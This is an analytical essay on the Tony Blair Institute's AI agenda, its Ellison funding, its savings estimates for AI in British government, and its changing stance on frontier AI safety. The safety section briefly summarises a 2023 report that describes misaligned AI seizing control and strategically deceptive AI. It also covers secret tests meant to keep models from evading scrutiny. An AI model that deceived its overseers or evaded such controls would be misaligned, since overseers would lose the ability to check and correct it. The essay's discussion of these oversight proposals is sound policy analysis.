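# The Tony Blair Institute's AI agenda for the state and Tony Blair's forecasts about AI

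## What is the Tony Blair Institute, who funds it, and when did it turn to AI?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company in London that publishes policy papers and places advisers inside governments. Tony Blair, Britain's Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, set it up in 2016. Since 2023 TBI has put artificial intelligence at the centre of its programme, arguing that governments should rebuild themselves around AI and data. Blair makes the same case in speeches and interviews, where he also forecasts how the technology will develop. TBI's largest known donor is the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle, a company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments. Disputes about TBI's advice on AI have therefore often turned to its funding.

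### What the institute does

After leaving office, Blair ran several charities and a consultancy, Tony Blair Associates. In a profile for UnHerd, McTague (2023) describes how the consultancy's work for governments such as Kuwait's and Kazakhstan's hurt Blair's reputation, and how he later merged these organisations into one not-for-profit body. Blair takes no salary from it. It is a British company without shareholders, and he is its only member, so he formally controls it.

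TBI has a policy unit, which writes papers, and a much larger advisory operation. The policy unit drew attention during the Covid pandemic, when it published on masks, mass testing and vaccine passports, and Blair called for a longer gap between vaccine doses shortly before the British government announced one. The advisers mostly work abroad, in teams working alongside a president or prime minister. McTague quotes a job advertisement for a country director in Eastern Europe, who would lead a team "embedded in country at the highest level of Government" and convince the leader which priorities TBI could support. Arrangements can be informal. Joyce Banda, a former president of Malawi, told McTague that she asked Blair for help at a state banquet and that he offered her three of his staff, with "no formal agreement or big ceremony".

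Advisory work accounted for $79.4m of TBI's $81m turnover in 2021. In *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?*, published in the left-wing Morning Star, Hughes writes that TBI made most of its 2022 income by advising foreign governments. But TBI says that donations and business partnerships let it do "the great bulk" of its consulting at no cost to the governments it advises. If so, the $79.4m includes a good deal of donors' money.

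The Tony Blair Institute (TBI)'s *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) gives a turnover of $161.3m, costs of $163m, an average of 786 staff and a presence in more than 40 countries, consistent with Blair's rough count of 40 in 2024. These were the most recent accounts that journalists were citing in September 2026. Turnover had doubled in three years. Press reports put the staff at 700 to 900. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) compares TBI with two well-known British think tanks, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, which had incomes of £4.3m in 2023–24. The comparison is a little unfair because those two do not run consultancies in dozens of countries, but no other British think tank works on anything like this scale.

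### The turn to AI

In 2017 Blair recruited a policy team under the heading "renewing the centre" to find answers to populism, and until December 2019 he spent much of his own energy on the campaign for a second Brexit referendum. Technology was a lower priority for TBI in its early years, though Blair was already urging politicians and technologists to talk to each other in a 2019 interview with the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 2020 TBI was drafting an AI policy for Ethiopia, which was then on the brink of civil war. The draft, which Geoghegan and Bulman saw, recommended self-driving cars and praised the country's "ideal terrain variations" for testing them. One of its writers questioned the idea in a comment on the text.

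The pandemic moved technology up. Blair and Ellison started a programme called Tech for Development, which they took to Ghana, Rwanda and Senegal free of charge, with the aim of building electronic health records that would tell governments who had had a vaccine. According to TBI's own financial documents, it offered "tech-related support" to one in five of its client countries in 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31 December 2022* (2023), TBI describes its business as advice on strategy, policy and delivery, "unlocking the power of technology across all three". (TBI published that summary in October 2023, so some hindsight may have gone into it.)

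AI then became central to TBI's work within about eighteen months. In February 2023 Blair published a report with William Hague, who had led the Conservative opposition against him two decades earlier. They called for a "strategic state", meaning a government reorganised around science and technology, and presented this as a project either party could adopt. AI was one of several technologies they had in mind. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text). In June Blair and Hague published a second report that made AI the highest priority and proposed, among much else, a national laboratory for advanced AI with the placeholder name Sentinel. In 2024 TBI published a series of papers titled *Governing in the Age of AI*, which applied AI to the work of government itself. The whole programme became known as the "Reimagined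 State". TBI calls this its "central thesis" in its 2024 accounts, and describes more than 90 per cent of its 122 active projects as technology-driven.

Blair's turn to AI did not require much change in his views. He wanted identity cards when he was prime minister and wants digital ones now. One former employee told McTague that Blair was "fatalist" about technology, as he had once been about globalisation, believing that a large force was coming whatever anyone did and that a leader's job was to adapt the country to it. He did come to rank AI higher among technologies in the first half of 2023, and a new report on AI three months after GPT-4 looks like a reaction to events.

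The institute changed more deeply and earlier, between 2020 and 2022. The percentages should be treated with some caution, because "tech-related support" and "technology-driven" are TBI's own categories, and an organisation that wants to look technological can relabel its projects. But former staff also say the work itself changed. McKinsey consultants took senior posts and clashed with colleagues from humanitarian and development backgrounds, and several policy specialists left after a restructuring put the advisory business first. TBI denied to McTague that it had demoted policy work.

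### What Larry Ellison has paid and promised

Ellison and Blair have dealt with each other since at least 2003, when they posed in Downing Street to mark Ellison's gift of supplies to 40 specialist schools. Ellison's foundation has supported TBI since 2019, when, according to McTague, it gave $10m and committed another $20m. A database of American grants called Granted dates a $10m gift to Blair's foundation in New York to 2020, which may be the same money. By 2021 Ellison's foundation had given $33m and planned to give another $49m.

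After that the payments are easier to trace, because American private foundations must list their grants in their annual tax returns. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, a profile compiled from those returns, shows three grants to TBI, of $44.0m, $52.5m and $70.0m. Kindora dates each grant a year late, but other databases place them in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table compares the grants with the foundation's total charitable spending, from ProPublica's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, and with TBI's turnover, as reported by Hughes and TBI.

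| Year | Ellison foundation's grant to TBI | Foundation's total charitable spending | TBI turnover | Grant as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $44.0m | $45.2m | $121m | 36% |
| 2023 | $52.5m | $54.7m | $145.3m | 36% |
| 2024 | $70.0m | $76.4m | $161.3m | 43% |

The shares are approximate because TBI may record a gift in a different year from the one in which the foundation paid it. TBI depends on Ellison for about two-fifths of its income. The foundation, which has no paid officers and Ellison as its sole director, gives almost all its money to TBI.

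TBI usually says that Ellison is one of many major funders. It does have others, though the Gates Foundation's grants are far smaller than his. The foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2021) grant notice records $2.9m for Covid vaccine delivery in Africa, and its *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025) notice records $350,000 to strengthen Ethiopia's state AI institute. Still, Ellison's money explains only part of TBI's growth. Between 2021 and 2024, turnover rose by about $80m and his yearly gift by perhaps $37m.

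Geoghegan and Bulman put the total that Ellison's foundation has "donated or pledged" since 2021 at £257m or more, the figure most people now quote. A large part of that was pledged rather than paid. Intellispect's *The Larry Ellison Foundation* lists two entries for TBI in the 2022 return, $44m and $271.9m. The foundation spent only $45.2m that year, so it cannot have paid the larger sum then. The same return lists $919,000 for a gorilla charity, which the foundation paid in 2023, and this suggests that the $271.9m was also approved for later years. With the $44m and the $33m from 2021, the total is about $349m, or close to £257m at the September 2025 exchange rate. If this reading is right, the foundation had paid TBI roughly $200m by the end of 2024 and still owed it about $150m.

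The stated purpose of all three grants is to support "effective governance work in Africa". Benedict Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, has said that there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", and the tax returns are consistent with the claim about ringfencing. But a donor who covers the African work frees other income for use in London, so the stated purpose does not rule out an indirect benefit to TBI's work there.

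### The conflict-of-interest charge

The most detailed case against TBI is an investigation by Geoghegan and Bulman for the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale, which the New Statesman published in September 2025. The reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, and obtained government documents under freedom of information law. They do not suggest that anyone broke the law.

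Some links between TBI and Oracle are documented. Awo Ablo, a senior TBI executive, joined Oracle's board. In 2022, the year Oracle bought the health-records company Cerner for almost $30bn, Blair recorded a video for Oracle praising unified electronic health records. Other links are known from staff recollections. Staff describe joint retreats that had begun by 2023, and Oracle employees who put meetings in their calendars to "scope out opportunities". A former senior adviser said that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". Another former employee felt drawn into "tech sales". One recalled that officials in Kenya had heard the Oracle pitch so often that they spoke of "Uncle Larry". Some worried that free Oracle cloud services would trap poor countries into paying later. In 2021, Rwanda issued a tender to escape what it called the "very high cost" of its Oracle systems.

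Two employees also said that passages about risk disappeared from their draft reports. This allegation matters more than the retreats for readers of TBI's AI papers, though it rests on the two employees' accounts and the investigation does not print the drafts. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst at TBI in 2022 and 2023, said under his own name that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about power supply and cybersecurity in African countries, and that TBI pressed drones and AI on governments struggling with hunger and mass unemployment.

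TBI replied that it and Oracle are "two separate entities" that collaborate to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology provider. It said it stays out of its clients' procurement and that governments decide which provider to use. Oracle and the foundation did not respond to the reporters.

In Britain, the argument is based on several policy positions that would suit Oracle. In August 2024, TBI said there were "good reasons" to build new NHS digital records with an existing Oracle system, and called using a platform from Palantir, a rival, "a controversial option". A later paper proposed linking data from the health service, the benefits department and the tax authority, all Oracle customers. In February 2025, Ellison told Blair on a stage in Dubai that countries should unify their data and that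 the NHS's was too "fragmented". In a paper published two weeks later, TBI used the same word to describe Britain's data infrastructure.

The Dubai episode is the most quotable evidence here but probably the weakest, because few institutions start and finish a major policy paper in a fortnight, and TBI had already called for a "single front door" to NHS data in May 2024. The preference for a named Oracle system is harder to dismiss, because a general faith in technology would not explain the choice of supplier. Even so, a health service can have ordinary reasons to extend a system it knows, and the investigation cites no document in which Ellison or Oracle asks for the recommendation.

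The one documented favour is an introduction. Government records show that Blair, in a private meeting, encouraged Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research body in Oxford that Ellison funds. This was a small favour, but TBI had considerable access to that government. One of its staff, Tom Westgarth, worked inside the technology department on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin add in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Kirsty Innes, who once ran TBI's digital government unit, later became a special adviser in the same department.

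Blair's motive can only be inferred, and the order of events does not settle it. Ellison's foundation had apparently approved the $271.9m by the end of 2022, before either of the Blair–Hague reports. A critic can say that the money bought the agenda, but it is at least as likely that Ellison chose a former prime minister who already agreed with him. Some people who had worked with Blair told McTague that nobody could judge his enthusiasm without considering the donations, while others thought him sincere and a little "naive". Blair's long record better fits the view that he was already convinced. The money better explains how his personal conviction became the focus of an organisation of nearly 800 people.

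A newer dispute concerns TBI's Global Network for Change, whose corporate members include Microsoft, Amazon, Uber and BP. In *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) describe internal documents they obtained about the network. Membership starts at $25,000 a year and offers "networking" around party conferences and a larger part in policy debates. The quotation in the title comes from Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. TBI said that it had done nothing improper, that it does not lobby for members, and that the network is no different from any other sponsorship that covers the cost of events. Five days later, in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, Geoghegan (2026) reported a single anonymous source's claim that one company had paid £500,000 to join. TBI declined to answer questions about the claim and accused the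 reporters of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda".

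## What does the institute want AI to do in government, and are its savings estimates sound?

TBI wants AI to do much of the routine work of the British state, and has valued this at roughly £40bn a year. It set out the plan in a blueprint written with Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for public bodies, and published on 20 May 2024, two days before Rishi Sunak called a general election. A paper on the public-sector workforce, published in July, five days after Labour won, explains more fully how TBI estimated the savings.

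### The May 2024 blueprint

*Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) begins with what it calls a "doom loop". Public services depend on labour, and pay has to keep up with the rest of the economy even when caseworkers handle no more cases than before. Costs therefore rise, governments hold down salaries and put off investment, good staff leave and backlogs grow. Ministers usually respond by spending more or providing less, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues think AI could spare them that choice.

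The institute imagines three systems in place by 2030. Every citizen would have a digital public assistant, available by app, website, voice or kiosk, that would work out which services they qualify for and replace most forms. Officials would work alongside AI tools on a shared platform called MAST (Multidisciplinary AI Support Team), which would sort cases, help answer freedom of information requests and eventually decide simple cases. Ministers and senior officials would use a National Policy Twin, a computer model built on data from across government, to compare hundreds of possible policies and track how existing ones were working.

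The institute wants a Downing Street unit called AI Mission Control, whose chief executive would report to the prime minister, to build the foundations for using AI in government. The unit would link departments' data, pay AI specialists at least 75 per cent of private-sector rates, and commission specialised language models for legislation and national security. The institute also wants the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, to judge value for money in a way that lets departments risk more failures.

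Faculty has a commercial interest in the plan. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the foreword with Blair, and one of the examples of AI already at work is a system that Faculty built for the NHS during the pandemic. The plan requires thousands of new tools, most of them built with help from private AI firms. Some of the people estimating the costs could therefore expect to bid for the work, though that does not make the plan wrong.

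### A disability claim in the proposed system

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. In 2024 a claim took 15 weeks on average, and 780,000 cases were waiting, 290,000 of them new claims.

In the 2030 version, the claimant's assistant checks data that departments already hold and tells her she may qualify. Departments answer each other's questions with a yes or no, so one office can confirm that someone is over 65 without sharing a date of birth. If something is missing, the assistant asks for it in conversation or reads it from a scanned document. It shows her how likely the claim is to succeed, and she decides whether to go ahead.

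How a claim is decided depends on how far the AI system has progressed under a principle of "earned autonomy". A new system starts as a "shadow". It and an official decide each claim separately, and the official's corrections help to train it. Once it has proved accurate, it becomes a "helper", and the official reads its suggested decision with a short explanation, then approves it or sends it for review. A mature system is a "co-worker" that makes most decisions alone, while officials check a random tenth. Complicated claims go to a specialist, and the claimant's assistant can supply information on her behalf. A named official is accountable for every decision. Anyone can opt out of automated decisions, though with "a different standard of waiting times", which presumably means a longer wait.

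PIP is a hard case for this design. Pre-approval works best with facts a database can hold, such as age or income. A PIP decision depends on how a condition affects someone's daily life, and two assessors can reasonably disagree about that. Randomly checking one decision in ten is a good way to measure how often the system errs, but it misses about nine in ten of the wrong refusals. Claimants whose wrong refusals are missed have to rely on the explanation they receive, their right to a review, and separate models that look for bias.

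The short-term promise for PIP is more modest. Macon-Cooney and colleagues calculate that better triage could clear the new claims in ten months, for less than £100,000, if it let staff process 30 per cent more cases, and in three months if it let them process 90 per cent more. The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, and the 90 per cent figure comes from the National Crime Agency, where AI helps investigators sort referrals about organised crime. The blueprint describes the agency's result as a 90 per cent rise in productivity in one chapter and a 90 per cent cut in processing time in another, which would mean a tenfold rise in productivity. Sorting crime referrals is also very different from assessing a disability.

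### From new tools to a new operating model

The PIP queue has since grown to 826,609 people waiting for a decision, according to *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026). The paper, which TBI published in January 2026, brings together the institute's earlier proposals for the Reimagined State. The 2024 blueprint mostly proposed new tools for existing departments, but Large and Wain want to replace the way public services run, starting with a universal digital ID that links each citizen to their records and entitlements. National platforms for services such as health and education would build on this ID, as would software that analyses in real time how well services are performing. Ministers would "signal and steer", using live data to set thresholds, and would rely less on central command and inspections after the event. Funding would go to tools that worked, and institutions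 would no longer have locked budgets.

TBI returned to the subject in September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down. Koopman (2026) reports in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* that TBI now combined its plan to overhaul government with a call for much more independent testing of AI. TBI had also shifted its emphasis from savings to the risks of delay. Blair wrote that countries which had failed to absorb major technologies suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage", and TBI warned that "doing less" could harm national security as well as growth.

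### How TBI calculated the savings

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) covers nearly 6 million employees, whose pay cost £240bn in 2022–23. The institute released it with a companion paper on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits such as Personal Independence Payment.

TBI took about 20,000 job tasks from O*NET, an American government database of what people do in roughly 900 occupations. It used GPT-4 to estimate which of these tasks AI could help with and how much time it would save, counting sensors and advanced robots as AI as well as software. TBI combined the results with British survey data on who does which job, and concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of all working time.

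A fifth of £240bn is £48bn. TBI counted only part of this as a saving, because 2.3 million people work in professions that are already short of staff, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. It assumed that AI would cut their unpaid overtime and improve their work, with no job losses. This lowers the estimated saving from a fifth of working time to a sixth, worth £41bn a year or 1.5 per cent of GDP.

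Even in TBI's "ambitious" scenario, departments need two parliamentary terms to largely finish the rollout, because government IT projects typically take nearly four years and have narrower aims than this one. TBI put the cost of better data systems, AI specialists, technology, training and redundancies at £4bn a year in the first term, £7bn a year in the second and about £4bn a year after that. Subtracting the long-run £4bn from the gross saving of £41bn leaves a net saving of £37bn a year, or nearly 1.3 per cent of GDP. If AI improved enough to save a further 1 per cent of working time each year, the net saving would reach 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050.

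### Why the annual figures differ

Press reports gave other savings estimates. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported £10bn a year by the end of the new parliament and £34bn by the end of the next. TechRadar's *Former PM Blair pushes AI adoption to save UK public sector billions* gave £12bn a year by the end of the parliament, for several policies that Blair presented at TBI's conference. Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different stages of the rollout or different sets of policies.

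| Saving per year | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10bn | AI across the public sector | End of first parliament | Dunton |
| £12bn | Several policies together | End of first parliament | TechRadar |
| £34bn | AI across the public sector | End of second parliament | Dunton |
| £37bn | Wage savings after running costs | Full use | Tony Blair Institute |
| £41bn | Wage savings before costs | Full use | Tony Blair Institute |
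| £40bn | Productivity gains | Average of first five years | Macon-Cooney and colleagues |

The five-year figures in the last row are the problem. The blueprint's £40bn a year is close to the July paper's estimate for full use, and it was not out of line with other estimates in 2024. The Institute for Public Policy Research had estimated £24bn a year from generative AI, and the government's own digital office £58bn. But Macon-Cooney and colleagues multiply the £40bn by five to get £200bn over five years, against costs of £9.2bn, as if every department had the full benefit from the start. The July paper allows for the rollout and estimates a net saving of £15bn over the first five years, with costs of about £20bn. Within seven weeks, TBI had published two estimates of the five-year gain, one about thirteen times the other. Different definitions may explain a little of the gap, since the blueprint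 counts "productivity gains" and the later paper counts wages. The £200bn figure is better known, but £15bn is a much better estimate of what a government could hope for in one term.

### Time, money and jobs

Even the £15bn would become a cash saving only if departments employed fewer people or avoided hiring more, because an official who saves an hour a day still draws the same salary. TBI acknowledges this. It says the government could reinvest the gains in frontline staff, and that 1 per cent of GDP would pay for an NHS workforce about a third larger. The government could instead cut the public workforce by a sixth, around a million people, and keep the savings. TBI's forecast that AI could lower public debt by 27 percentage points of GDP by 2050 assumes these cuts.

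The average public employee costs about £41,000 in pay, so £41bn equals the pay for roughly a million jobs. But TBI has promised not to cut any of the 2.3 million jobs in short-staffed professions. The million would therefore have to come from the remaining 3.6 million or so, a cut of more than a quarter. The summary does not state this, and "around a sixth" sounds much milder.

Dunton reports a higher figure of 1.15 million jobs, over two parliaments according to the article's standfirst but over two decades according to its text. Over two decades, this is about 1 per cent of the workforce a year, which retirements could cover. Over two parliaments, it is about 2 per cent a year, and many more people would need redundancy payments.

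TBI has also published a much smaller estimate, which covers the whole economy. Gilbert + Tobin's *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*, a summary by an Australian law firm, quotes TBI's best guess that AI's effect on British unemployment would peak "in the low hundreds of thousands" and then fade. The two estimates can both be right, because the smaller one measures unemployment rather than jobs lost, and most people who lose a job find another.

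### GPT-4 as the judge

All of these calculations start from GPT-4's assessments of the O*NET tasks. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the news site 404 Media that TBI might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, and written down the answers. Michael Veale, who studies technology law at University College London, also criticised TBI for getting its figures from ChatGPT. TBI replied that it had built on earlier research and had not simply asked ChatGPT.

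The reply is partly fair. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had people and GPT-4 rate how much language models could speed up O*NET tasks, and the two sets of ratings broadly agreed. The Tony Blair Institute also compared its results with a study of real workers. Its method gave time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project management specialists. The institute describes these figures as very close to what the study measured, and random answers would be unlikely to match that well.

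Two occupations are too few for a strong check, though, and both are close to management consulting. The study was probably the experiment with consultants that the blueprint cites, in which people using GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also set a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities. Consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get that task right than those without it. An estimate of time saved leaves out such mistakes, which matter more when handling benefits claims than when preparing slides.

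TBI's reason for trusting the model is also weak. TBI describes studies like its own as using ChatGPT as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd", since the model learned from text by a vast number of people. Crowds judge well when each member has some first-hand knowledge of the subject. Hardly anyone whose writing went into GPT-4 had used such a system in a public office, so the text it learned from on this subject was mostly guesswork. Bender is right that this is not measurement. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable AI systems, has piloted a better method, in which people carry out tasks based on O*NET in a controlled setting.

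### Evidence from real offices

*Mapping the potential*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), found that about 41 per cent of public-sector time goes on activities that generative AI could support. This is close to TBI's 40 per cent but doesn't confirm it, because TBI's figure is a share of tasks, not time, and supporting an activity may save a lot of time or very little. To save a fifth of all working time, generative AI would have to halve the time spent on those activities, though TBI also counts robots and older kinds of AI, so some of its saving could come from those. The study found the most scope in education, at 49 per cent, and the least in healthcare, at 33 per cent. But TBI exempts some teachers from cuts, so their saved hours would not lower the pay bill.

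Government trials found smaller savings than TBI estimated. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 per cent of a working day, while TBI's estimate of a fifth would be an hour and a half. The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial with 1,000 licences in the same months. Its evaluators found that Copilot sped up writing and summarising, but that people who used it to analyse spreadsheets were slower and did worse work. They found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

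The trials do not refute TBI, because they tested a 2024 office assistant in jobs that had not been redesigned. AI systems have improved greatly since then. TBI's main estimate was also based on the AI of 2024, so it may now understate what the technology can do.

The more serious doubt is whether the state can turn that ability into output. When TBI wrote the workforce paper, public-sector productivity had been flat for more than 25 years, even as email and the web spread. Doing the same work with a sixth fewer staff would raise output per worker by a fifth. Automation has saved far less so far. A Department for Work and Pensions team founded in 2017 had saved £54m by the time of the blueprint, about 0.14 per cent of £40bn. Large and Wain note that between 2019 and 2024 resources for public services rose by almost 25 per cent but output rose by only 14 per cent. They blame a labour-intensive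 model and conclude that Britain needs a new one, but the same figures could also be a reason to expect little from the next reform.

In *Why we need a Scaling State*, Hill (2026) compares AI with the electric motor. Factories could buy motors in the 1880s but got little from them until the 1920s, when managers rearranged the factory floor around them. This delay supports TBI's view that pilots are not enough, but counts against its timetable. When Hill's think tank, Re:State, surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025, only 30 per cent used AI at work, and 59 per cent of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. It now seems reasonable to guess that AI could save a fifth of desk workers' time. To turn that into £37bn a year within two parliaments, the British state would have to roll out AI faster than it has earlier technology and cut jobs on a scale that no recent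 government has proposed.

### What the government has taken up

Keir Starmer's government adopted much that resembles the blueprint. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, and ministers said they would take forward all 50 recommendations. These include a National Data Library to open up public data, much more public computing power, and a "scan, pilot, scale" approach to AI in public services. In the same month the technology department announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. One sorts responses to public consultations. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had already identified this as a job for AI, and estimated that AI could cut the work on 30,000 responses from three months to 12 working days for a team of 25.

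The government adopted other ideas in altered form. Starmer put the central digital and AI teams in the technology department, whereas TBI had wanted a unit in Downing Street. In January 2026 the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website, beginning with job-seekers, a small step towards the digital public assistant. Starmer announced a national digital ID in September 2025 and said that people would need it to prove their right to work, then dropped that requirement in January 2026 after strong opposition. The National Policy Twin has no obvious counterpart.

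None of this shows that TBI caused the policies, and much of the programme was under way in Whitehall before the blueprint appeared. Labour had promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto. The blueprint's examples included chatbots for government websites and Redbox, a document-search tool that later became part of Humphrey, but officials were already testing both. TBI did have a direct route into the Action Plan through its seconded employee, Tom Westgarth.

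Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The first two stages of "earned autonomy" would easily meet that standard, because an official signs off every case. The third may not, because officials would check only one decision in ten.

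## How has the institute's position on frontier AI safety changed?

Since 2023 TBI has wanted independent experts to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but it no longer presses for most of the stronger measures it once proposed alongside testing. In June 2023 Blair and Hague suggested that governments might ban some kinds of AI, require safety evaluations and coordinate a slowdown. In September 2026 TBI told governments not to hold AI back in response to public anxiety, just as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development.

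### What Blair and Hague proposed in 2023

At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, in *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) listed a similar danger among risks ranging from biased hiring software to chemical weapons. They wrote that AI systems smarter than humans might pursue their objectives by seizing "ultimate control" if developers had not properly aligned them with the goals people intend them to pursue.

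They did not think companies could manage this alone. Competition discouraged companies from putting safety first, and a company that controlled very advanced AI might become more powerful than a state. Officials could not regulate systems they did not understand, and almost everyone who understood them worked in private laboratories.

Sentinel was meant to give the state that understanding. Its staff would develop ways to examine, contain and control advanced AI systems. They would work out which safety tests were worth running and keep some secret, so that nobody could help a model evade scrutiny by training it on the questions. They would follow the frontier closely and advise Britain and its partners, but would not try to advance capabilities. They would also fund research into other kinds of AI, especially algorithms that people can interpret, because Blair and Hague thought companies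 were concentrating too much on large language models.

As part of its advisory work, Sentinel might judge when superintelligence was likely to be less than two years away, and then "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". The slowdown appears in a single clause of a long report. Blair and Hague did not explain who would have to slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a company that refused.

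They were much more specific about what Sentinel needed, and warned that it would probably fail without any of the following:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge, for which they cited the roughly £1bn a year that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had been spending;
- freedom to hire and spend quickly, like the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder with unusual independence;
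- a technical expert in charge, perhaps the head of a leading AI laboratory;
- tight security, to keep hostile states from stealing dangerous models and to keep dangerous systems contained.

It would be better to fund nothing, they added, than to fund something too small to matter globally.

Companies could begin by pledging to give Sentinel their code. With enough international support, governments could turn the pledge into law, make membership compulsory for large AI companies and require evaluations of the most capable models. The evaluation requirement would cover only models that companies wanted to supply to member governments, not public releases.

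Within five years Sentinel was to become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Blair and Hague also wanted a United Nations treaty on the most urgent risks. They thought governments should discuss banning AI that copies itself or deceives strategically. They also said that highly capable AI agents, which act on their own, might be too dangerous to develop. Laboratories would report any training run as large as GPT-4's.

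Much of the report, however, argued that Britain should move faster on AI. Blair and Hague wanted ten times as much new public computing power as the government planned, and lighter regulation than the European Union's. They saw safety research as a way for Britain to attract talent and investment. TBI's later enthusiasm for adoption was therefore consistent with the report, though the balance between safety and adoption did change.

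### The Alan Turing Institute

Blair and Hague wanted to redirect money to Sentinel from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably" failed to keep the country at the cutting edge. Money was not the only reason, they argued, since the Canadian institute Mila had done better on a fairly low budget. Under their plan, the Turing would have wound down its AI work and concentrated on digital twins, computer models of real systems.

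The government did not do this. The Turing was still doing AI research in September 2024, when its director of public policy, Helen Margetts, co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed the Turing to concentrate on defence and national security, and hinted that its funding depended on doing so. This would have changed the Turing's programme without creating the new laboratory that Blair and Hague had wanted.

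### How the AI Security Institute compares with Sentinel

The AI Security Institute (AISI) resembles Sentinel, but the dates give little reason to credit Blair and Hague with it. The government launched its Foundation Model Taskforce, which grew into AISI, in April 2023, two months before their report. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park safety summit six days before the report. Blair and Hague praised the taskforce, asked for it to get more money and proposed Sentinel as a separate body. They may have strengthened the case for a permanent institute, but the government was already moving towards one.

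| Feature | Sentinel, as proposed in 2023 | AISI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test and control advanced AI, and help invent safer kinds | Test frontier AI for risks to security, the economy and the public |
| Budget | Judged against DeepMind's £1bn a year | £400m to the end of the decade, or about £60m a year |
| Legal powers | None at first, with compulsory evaluations possible later | None |
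| Access to models | Company pledges, perhaps followed by law | Voluntary, often before release |
| International role | Core of a global regulator within five years | Cooperation with similar institutes abroad |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has done a good deal of what Blair and Hague wanted from a testing laboratory. It evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models, and with attracting skilled people to government for less than the private sector pays.

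AISI, with about a sixteenth of DeepMind's old budget, should hardly have been worth funding by Blair and Hague's standard. They seem to have overestimated what testing costs. Their figure makes more sense for inventing new kinds of AI, which requires large training runs. AISI has not tried to do that on anything like DeepMind's scale.

The bigger difference is that AISI has no power to make a company share a model. It depends on goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access has been under threat. AISI is not asking for more authority either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

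The global regulator that Blair and Hague hoped to see by 2028 does not exist. At least ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that companies could face overlapping evaluations if each government develops its own standards. Blair and Hague wanted to prevent this by building one institution that other countries could join.

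### The 2024 position paper

In the summer of 2024 the new Labour government was drafting an AI bill. The press reported that it would make companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn AISI into a body that operates at arm's length from ministers. TBI brought together people from industry, universities and campaign groups for a paper advising on the bill. Only two of the paper's six authors worked for TBI. The contributors included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, policy staff from Microsoft and Meta, and researchers who specialise in AI risk. According to an editor's note, co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point, so the paper is better evidence of what this group could accept than of what TBI wanted.

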